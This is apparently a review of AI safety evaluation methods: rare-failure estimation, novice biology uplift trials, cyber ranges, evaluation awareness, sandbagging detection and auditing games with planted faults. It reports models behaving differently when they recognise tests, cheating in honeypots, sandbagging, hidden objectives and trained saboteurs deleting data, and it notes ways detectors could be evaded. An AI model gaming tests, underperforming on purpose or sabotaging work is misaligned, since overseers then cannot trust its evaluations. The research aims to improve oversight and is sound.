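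Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a day's 100 million messages would be an increase of five orders of magnitude. They expect the trend to continue, but they have not tested it that far, and they always drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same source.

### Later methods for estimating rare rates

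Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replace the fixed sentence with the probability of any harmful reply. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample k replies from it and correct for the alteration:

estimated p = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / P′(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the grader labels reply xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and P′ is the unsafe version's. If 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and it was 2,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones. On five small open models, the method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

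Angell and colleagues also show that testing one reply per prompt can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took a single reply to each, but it answered 74% at least once when they took 10,000. Rewording a prompt can also change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings.

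Forecasts based on 30% of about 7,700 reworded requests came close to the actual worst case among the other 70%. This is a weak test of extrapolation, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare failures using only a model's replies. They work in stages, each time keeping the most extreme fraction of prompts and generating similar ones that are at least as extreme. If they keep the top 10% in each of four stages, and 30% of the final prompts cause the failure, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. They tried this on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and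 Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the failures they tested were runaway length and repetition, which come in degrees that a program can measure, and they assembled the prompts at random from word fragments. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the failures occur in deployment.

Kim and colleagues' method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more often and reweights the results. It needed up to 156 times fewer samples than random testing. However, it can learn only from observed failures, and the researchers left out models that failed too rarely on a given template. Similarly, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest events and return an estimate of zero.

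### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

Red-teamers search for failures, often with software that rewrites a prompt thousands of times until one version causes a failure. A single success proves that the failure can happen, which may be enough to delay a release if the reply is a working recipe for a weapon. It doesn't show how often the failure will happen, because users might never type that prompt, or one of them might post it online and thousands might copy it the next day.

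A search that finds no failures doesn't give a bound of 3/n on the failure rate either, because the attempts are neither independent nor drawn from real use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter and miss common ones caused by inputs it didn't cover. A developer therefore needs both searches and tests sampled from real use. OpenAI says that red-teaming remains necessary for failures too rare to appear in replayed conversations.

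### Triggers that the sample does not contain

Suppose a model behaves well until it gets access to a company's payment system, and then sometimes sends money without permission. If none of the test conversations includes a payment system, the model will pass every test, however many there are. If a share w of real use contains a condition that the tests lack, n clean tests bound the overall failure rate only at about

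w + 3/n

With payment access in 1 in 10,000 messages, 30 million clean tests still allow about 10,000 failures a day in 100 million messages.

Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts doesn't help predict failures that occur only in conditions the evaluation never sampled, because it assumes that future failures lie further along the same trend. For example, the ten highest risk scores among ordinary chats contain no information about what happens when the model can move money. Reweighting methods can correct for sampling a condition too rarely, but they need at least some samples of it. A deliberate search can find a failure that involves moving money only if the searcher thinks to give the model a payment system.

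When the condition is a new tool, the developer knows about it and can keep w small by giving access to a few users first. But nobody can estimate w if the condition is unknown.

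## Dangerous-capability tests and trials with people

Some harms occur only if a person acts on what a model tells them. For example, a chatbot's explanation of how to grow a virus hurts nobody unless someone can use it in a laboratory. Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out what a model knows or can do in fields such as virology and hacking, and use the scores to judge what a malicious person could do with its help. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person could do with the model than without it.

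### From a written answer to a laboratory result

A high score on a virology test means that a novice could do harm with the model's help only if several assumptions hold.

| From | To | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A high test score | Knowledge that laboratory work requires | The questions cover the problems that come up in practice |
| Knowledge | Good advice | The model answers a beginner's vague question as well as an expert's precise one |
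| Good advice | Good decisions | The novice follows correct advice and notices mistakes |
| Good decisions | Success at one task | The novice has the manual skill, or learns it in time |
| Success at one task | A finished virus | The same person succeeds at every task, gets the materials and equips a laboratory |
| A finished virus | Added harm | The person wants to cause harm and would have failed with only a search engine |

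A written test provides evidence only for the first row. By early 2025, models already scored very high on such tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the later assumptions directly. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

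Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no protocols, and chose their own materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance. They lowered the standard for virus production after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group.

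Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives each task's success rates in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

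The last row shows the main outcome, which four people achieved with models and five without. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. The 27% is well above the trial's 95% interval for that group, which is about 2% to 13%. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points is also very unlikely, because the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points. But the predicted ratio of 2.25 (27/12) is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that novices with mid-2025 models rarely completed the core tasks, but much weaker evidence that the models made little relative difference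 to the completion rate.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that they help at all. The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

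Success was concentrated in a few people. About nine participants in the internet group produced the virus, and five of them also completed DNA assembly, although only 18% of the whole group did. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, so if skill at virus production and DNA assembly had been unrelated, about 2% (0.12 × 0.18) would have completed all three tasks, but three times as many did. A risk estimate that multiplies average success rates will therefore miss the able novices, who are most likely to finish.

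### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that they solved on a computer, with models from the same period. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, it rose from 5% to 28%, while experts working without models scored 22%.

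In the headline result, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4, which is the number to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42. On that scale, with a baseline of 5%, the interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the trial's 0.74 to 2.62. Models probably helped more on the computer than in the laboratory, but the two studies don't quite prove it.

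The studies differ in more than their setting. Only ten people did most of Zhang and colleagues' written tests, alternating between working with and without models. Novices can also give a written question to the model word for word, but when their cells are dying in the lab, they have to work out what to ask.

On one long virology task, models gave no measurable help (53% with them and 58% without). Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage. If so, part of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

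### Why novices gained less in the laboratory

The results for individual tasks don't fit well with the obvious explanation, practical skill. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. Models didn't raise the success rate for DNA assembly, although much of that task is choosing the right sequences on a computer. Participants' ratings fit the explanation better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

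In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs and found a reason for the lack of uplift. In the model group, 60 people requested materials for DNA assembly, and the original study counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 made a choice that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect advice.

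Bad advice can explain why the model group did poorly, but it doesn't by itself explain why the two groups did about equally well. Explaining that also requires knowing how often the internet group made the same wrong choices. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the looser count.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture, and some people hardly used the models. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had help from models, scoring 49% against 25% on a molecular biology test. But heavier users in the laboratory trial weren't clearly more successful at cell culture. The odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable benefit from heavier use.

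Low statistical power accounts for much of the uncertainty. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A non-significant result is about 64% likely if models double the odds and at least 95% likely if they have no effect. The likelihood ratio is about 0.67, so "no significant difference" alone should lower the odds that models have this doubling effect by only about a third. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, since fewer people succeeded with models than without.

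Finally, the written tests may measure knowledge but not the ability to apply it. In *LabBench*, a company preprint, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The best models met only about 41% of the criteria, but one-sentence hints showed they often had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data, because benchmarks built from the charts in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory evidence.

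These explanations are compatible, but some are stronger than others. Low statistical power explains why the trial couldn't confirm a modest benefit, but not why so few people succeeded in either group. For DNA assembly, wrong advice that novices couldn't recognise as wrong fits the evidence better than a lack of manual skill. This matters for forecasting because developers can correct a model's advice much faster than people can acquire manual skill.

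### What the trial cannot say about later models

Most of the trial took place before August 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to affect much of the work. Since then, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that develops such tests, has reported that a pre-release model outperformed every expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the participants' chat logs and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could show greater uplift. These results are indirect evidence of greater uplift, since better advice helps only if the person who receives it can carry it out.

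The 2.62 upper limit therefore does not apply to models released in 2026, to experts, to teams or to people who have months to practise. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers, and they produced a virus that Active Site describes as generally simpler to build than influenza. Nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A low success rate under these conditions is some reassurance about the average novice with mid-2025 models, but one can't convert it into the probability of an attack.

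### Simulated and defended networks

In cyber tests, an agent can carry out an attack itself, so manual skill matters much less. The main assumption is that the simulated network resembles a real one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. Its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

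In May 2026, a newer version of the same model became the first to complete both ranges. This result is evidence about poorly defended networks. It also means the ranges are becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models, and AISI plans to add defended ones. In the same post, AISI called evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact".

The effect of defenders is easier to test than the effect of manual skill, because an evaluator can run the same attack with and without defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses this design, with language models as defenders that monitor the network and respond to intrusions. On undefended networks, attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. Evaluators still have to check a defended range against real networks, where the defenders may be better than a language model or may be off duty.

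### What a trial costs

According to METR's account, which comes from one of the trial's senior authors, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit 153 people and supervise them for eight weeks. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a release decision, so they can't run such a trial for every model.

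METR considers a lack of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench, another written biology test (unrelated to LabBench), $2.9 million. But an existing benchmark can test the next model for very little money, while a trial needs new participants. A trial would also need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%.

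### Using one trial to calibrate cheap tests

METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to validate the cheap benchmarks that developers run on every model between trials. Researchers would run the benchmarks on the same models that the trial participants used, then check which scores track the participants' success. Developers would use the benchmarks that do to estimate the uplift from the next model.

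A single overall result can't show how uplift changes with test score, because it gives only one point on the graph, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. Suppose a second trial, with a higher-scoring model, finds an uplift of 2.0 per task where the first found 1.2. If both estimates are as uncertain as the 1.42, the interval for the ratio between them runs from about 0.7 to 4.1, so researchers couldn't be sure that the higher-scoring model helped more.

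Researchers could learn much more from one trial by looking at its individual steps. They could write test questions about each of the 22 steps and check whether participants gained most where the models answered best. They could also give a new model the questions that participants asked and have experts grade its advice. Because those questions are in beginners' own words, this test would cover the second row of the table at the start of this section, which expert-written questions leave out. Only another trial could measure how novices react to the new advice.

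METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse. If a model is accessible only through the developer's servers and a trial finds that it gives dangerous help, the developer can tighten its safeguards. But if people have already downloaded the model's weights, the developer can't restrict those copies when a trial finishes six months later.

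## Models that recognise a test

Tests that use lists of harmful requests, simulated networks or replayed conversations can predict a model's behaviour after release only if the model acts in the test as it would in the same situation elsewhere. A model that recognises the test may act differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", but the term often covers several things that affect a score in different ways.

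### Recognising a test, guessing its purpose and acting on the guess

A model can recognise that it is being tested, guess what the test measures, and change its behaviour in response to either. Only the change in behaviour biases the score. If a model recognises every test but behaves exactly as it would for a real customer, its score is accurate.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured separately whether models could recognise a test and whether they could identify its purpose, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They asked nine models to tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 transcripts split evenly between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified a test's purpose 93% of the time when told in the prompt that it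 was a test, but about half the time when asked an open question with no hint. Neither result shows whether recognising a test would have changed the models' behaviour.

A model can recognise a test and still misjudge its purpose. In an example from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), testers want a model to refuse dangerous instructions. The model works out that it is being tested for alignment, but concludes that the test rewards following every instruction.

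If the cases are otherwise the same, the bias depends on two quantities:

failure rate in the test − failure rate in use = (r_test − r_use) × d

Here r is the share of cases that the model believes are tests, and d is the change in its failure rate when it believes this. Suppose a model believes that 80% of test cases and 5% of real cases are tests, and that this belief lowers its failure rate from 4% to 1%. It will fail 1.6% of the time in the test and 3.85% in use, so the test understates the failure rate in use by more than half. If d is zero, the bias is zero however often the model recognises the test.

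Because d is an average over all the guesses a model makes, it can also be small when individual guesses have large effects. If half the guesses make the model more careful and the other half make it less careful by the same amount, d is zero, but rewording the test so that one kind of guess becomes more common will change the score.

### OpenAI's comparison of a test with real use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares how six models at OpenAI behave in tests and in real work. The test gives an agent a long task and puts a warning, restriction or obstacle in its way, and the agent succeeds if it respects the warning. The real-work cases are similar situations taken from anonymised records of Codex use.

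All six models had success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in use, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave well only when someone is checking. In 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test.

The models' beliefs about what the test was measuring mattered more. The success rate was 46.1% across all attempts, 61.3% when a model's reasoning named the correct objective (respecting warnings), and 22.8% when it named resistance to injected instructions. An injected instruction is text that an attacker plants in a file or web page to take control of an agent, and a well-behaved agent ignores it. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an injected instruction will probably ignore the warning too, and so fail this test.

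Those percentages alone don't show that the wrong guess caused the failures. A weak model might both misread the test and handle warnings badly. Or a model might first decide to ignore a warning, then justify this by calling the warning an injection.

In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it an objective raised the rate substantially if the objective was correct and lowered it substantially if the objective was wrong. The agent's guess about the objective can therefore cause its behaviour.

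The experiment is weaker evidence that recognition itself has no effect. Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour only in attempts where it hadn't already noticed. If the models noticed as often as in the main comparison, those are 16 to 43% of attempts, so a 20-point effect of recognition would change the overall result by only 3 to 9 points. Naming the correct objective is also close to telling the model what to do, so it may have a larger effect than the model's own guess.

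Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap either. If every guess had been correct and 61.3% of attempts had succeeded, the overall success rate would have been about 15 points higher. That would more than close the smallest gap but close less than half of the largest. The gaps were largest for the models that most often named a wrong objective, which is consistent with wrong guesses explaining part of the gap.

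The researchers caution that they matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The matching is the bigger problem, because if the warnings in real Codex sessions were clearer or easier to obey than those in the test, the models would have done better in those sessions even if they had never recognised a test. A test with no signs of being artificial, but with warnings of the same difficulty, would distinguish between the two explanations.

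Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in use, and OpenAI takes this as a sign that the test remains useful for comparing models. Six models provide only modest support for this, since two unrelated rankings of six would correlate at 0.5 or more about 15% of the time. The test is much less useful for estimating how often a model ignores warnings. The gap between test and use ranges from 10 to 37 points, so a developer can't correct a new model's score by adding a fixed amount.

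### Evidence that awareness makes models look safer

Other studies have found the bias people usually fear. In earlier tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which cites this work, adds that removing such reasoning can make covert actions more common. This is causal evidence because the researchers intervened on the reasoning.

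Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, may be a stronger case. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to misbehave. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line mentions agent behaviour and so hints at the objective as well as revealing the test.

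On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But peralice's impression is that the two lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. If that is right, much of the difference comes from how well each model recognises a honeypot, and a buyer who chose Fable 5.2 for its honesty would get a model about as honest as Claude Opus 5.5.

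*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, provides weaker evidence for the same bias. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This correlation may not be causal, because some scenarios may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to handle safely. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, the bias would be small unless the model often suspected a test. If it did so in a fifth of episodes, for example, the measured unsafe rate would be 36% instead of 39%.

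In one *SayDo* episode, the model recognised the scene as a simulated test and first reasoned that the right response might be to refuse the operator's order to pour a liquid. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. Recognising the test could have led it either to refuse or to pour.

Several other studies have found that signs of a test can make models behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real consequences. When Xiong and colleagues (2025) rewrote prompts to remove the signs of a test, deception fell by 25% on average, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post that reviews the field. But the rewritten prompts were also shorter and less structured, which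 may have affected the replies.

Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt stated that it would be graded and it could see the grader. A test with a visible grader would overestimate how often this model helps terrorists in ordinary use, but a test without one would not reveal that it ever helps them.

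What a model thinks a test measures could explain why evaluation awareness biases scores in both directions. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, suggests, without having measured it, that agents which expect a performance test put the task before safety, while agents which expect a safety test become too cautious. An evaluator who finds evaluation awareness therefore can't tell from that alone whether to adjust a score up or down.

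### Awareness changes from one model to the next

Awareness of being tested often grows during training, even when nobody trains for it. OpenAI's metagaming study followed the o3 model through a stage of training aimed only at capability. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning referred to such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Its behaviour didn't follow a single pattern. On a survey that tests for power-seeking, for example, the model reasoned more and more about oversight and rewards, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

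Researchers have tried to prevent models from recognising tests by removing training examples that mention evaluations. In one small training run, the model's awareness of being tested rose anyway, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

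More realistic tests help for a while. In OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues found recognition rates close to those in real use. But OpenAI has since warned that models can tell an environment is artificial from inconsistencies in a simulated tool's output, and that better models are more likely to notice them. The change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 suggests that an estimate of the bias can be out of date by the next version.

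### How Anthropic measures awareness

The simplest way to measure test awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses any recognition the model doesn't write down, and training can make such omissions more likely. On one OpenAI test, which gives an agent a reason to falsify logs, reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between late capability training and release, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight or rewards.

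Researchers can instead look inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of awareness of being tested in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audits, mostly without any mention in the written reasoning. However, a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies awareness. Anthropic has also used a second language model to describe internal activity in words, but that model can describe things that aren't there.

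Anthropic rates its recent models' awareness of being tested on a scale of 1 to 10. An investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores of at least 6 on 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

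The main criticism in that post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Readers can't work one out from the 43% figure. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 3% of transcripts. The rate without awareness would be 46% if awareness prevented misconduct in all of the 43%, and zero if awareness caused all the misconduct. Readers of the system card can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

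Another criticism in the post is that the figures don't show how common awareness is. Transcripts in which the model recognises the test but acts as it would have anyway score 5 or below, as do transcripts where the evidence is weak. The share of transcripts with any recognition could therefore be much higher than 43%.

Anthropic could estimate the effect by running the same scenarios with awareness suppressed, either by removing the clues or by altering the model's internal activity, and comparing the rates of misconduct. Large effects take few runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop like Fable 5.2's, from 34% to 7%, a tester needs about 34 runs in each condition, compared with about 2,400 for a drop from 57% to 53%. It is harder to confirm that the suppression worked, because it might stop the model from writing about the test but not from recognising it.

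Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts, and it intends to keep using evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

### Response patterns that don't fit

An outside auditor usually can't read a model's internal activity, but can check whether its answers form a plausible pattern. Psychologists use person-fit statistics for this when they suspect that someone has cheated or answered carelessly. These statistics build on item response theory. The usual one adds up the log-likelihoods of a model's responses and compares the total, ℓ, with what one would expect at the model's estimated level, θ:

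l_z = (ℓ − E) / SD

E and SD are the average and standard deviation of ℓ for models that really are at θ and answer as the theory predicts. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of answers is improbable for such a model.

Suppose two models each refuse six of the ten requests in a test whose items all have the same discrimination, so they get the same estimate of θ. A model at that level refuses each of the five easy requests 90% of the time and each of the five hard ones 30% of the time. The first model refuses all five easy requests and one hard one, and its l_z is 0.9. The second refuses two easy requests and four hard ones, and its l_z is −4.4. The second pattern is very unlikely to come from a model that treats all the items in the same way.

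In their study of eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 HarmBench items. They used system prompts that told a model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the extra caution raised the model's safety score. Some prompts applied to every item, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only to items containing a trigger phrase. The researchers set the threshold for person-fit to flag 10% of ordinary models.

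| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit | Typical rise in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category of harm | 90% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Every item | 35% | 1.69 |

Person-fit flagged at least 80% of the selective cases under each of the three wordings the researchers tried. It missed most of the uniform cases, flagging only 18 to 20% of them under two of the wordings, because a model that is more cautious about everything looks like a model with a higher θ. At a detection rate of 19%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.81/0.90, or 0.9, so it is almost no evidence that the model's caution is genuine.

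An auditor can detect uniform caution by comparing a new estimate of θ with a past one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated θ again from 40 items and flagged a model if the estimate had moved further than such a short test could plausibly explain. This caught 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97% of runs of every kind, though using both also produces the false alarms of each. Comparing estimates doesn't work for a newly trained model, which has no past estimate, or for a model that was just as cautious in the earlier test, because its two estimates will agree. A real improvement in safety can also move θ, so a flag from this comparison needs explaining but doesn't prove that something is wrong.

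A third check compares individual replies with earlier ones to see whether a service still runs the model the auditor tested. On 500 chosen items, it identified 13 of 14 distinct models. This helps when a provider quietly replaces a model after the evaluation, but not when the same model behaves differently in tests.

Person-fit could also miss the bias Hsu and Arnesen found, because it compares a model with the pool of models used to calibrate the items. If most of that pool mistook a genuine warning for an injected instruction, the item would look difficult, and a new model that made the same mistake would fit the expected pattern. A model that refuses every request in a harmful-request test also fits perfectly, because its estimated θ is so high that a refusal is expected on every item. Person-fit therefore can't show whether the best scores on a saturated benchmark are genuine.

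Prompts induced all the sandbagging in the experiment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models which vary their responses strategically might be harder to catch, and that their results don't show whether the checks would detect a model trained to evade them. The researchers have published the item values that determine which response patterns look normal, which would give such a model some help.

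## Testing an evaluation on models with planted problems

Because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had used prompts to make models overcautious, they could count how many of these models person-fit caught. An evaluator can check a whole safety evaluation in the same way, by running it on models with a known fault. Researchers call them "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. A blind test with model organisms, called an auditing game, is the most direct way to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates that determine what a clean result means.

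### How an auditing game works

A red team starts with an ordinary model and trains a fault into some copies of it. It gives other copies similar training without the fault. Almost any extra training changes a model's behaviour, so auditors might otherwise spot the faulty copies just by noticing a change. The red team then checks that the faulty copies misbehave. The auditors, or blue team, get the models without labels, run the evaluation within a time limit and state how likely each model is to be faulty. The share of faulty models they flag estimates the detection rate, and the share of sound models they flag estimates the false-alarm rate.

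The rules have to define in advance what counts as flagging a model as faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. To win, the blue team had to assign every faulty model a probability of at least 90% of being faulty, and every sound model a probability of at most 50%.

The choice of sound models can change the result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used two sound models that misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Claude. If the sound models had behaved as well as the released version, average scores alone would have been enough to identify all the faulty models. But an auditor who compared every model with the released version would have suspected the two sound ones too.

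### Results of the games

Anthropic researchers ran the first of these games in 2025, using one model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. The table lists that game and later exercises.

| Exercise | Faulty models found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, human teams | 1 model, found by 3 of 4 teams | none tested |
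| Ten planted behaviours, automated agent | 7 of 10 | not reported |
| Sandbagging, first round | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Faults from realistic training | 4 of 4 | milder concerns about all 4 |
| Overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Mythos Preview exercise | 0 of 1 | not reported |

The saboteur game comes closest to a real audit before release. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model for the three saboteurs and two other models. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly. Guessing by coin toss would achieve this about 3% of the time.

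The automated part of the audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averages and summaries of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A developer that publishes only average scores could therefore miss a saboteur even when its own tests had flagged incriminating transcripts.

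The sandbagging game went much worse for the auditors. The red team trained two of five models to underperform on some capability tests and gave the three sound models odd but harmless behaviors. After 160 hours of work, the blue team had flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three sound models, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that a model was sound.

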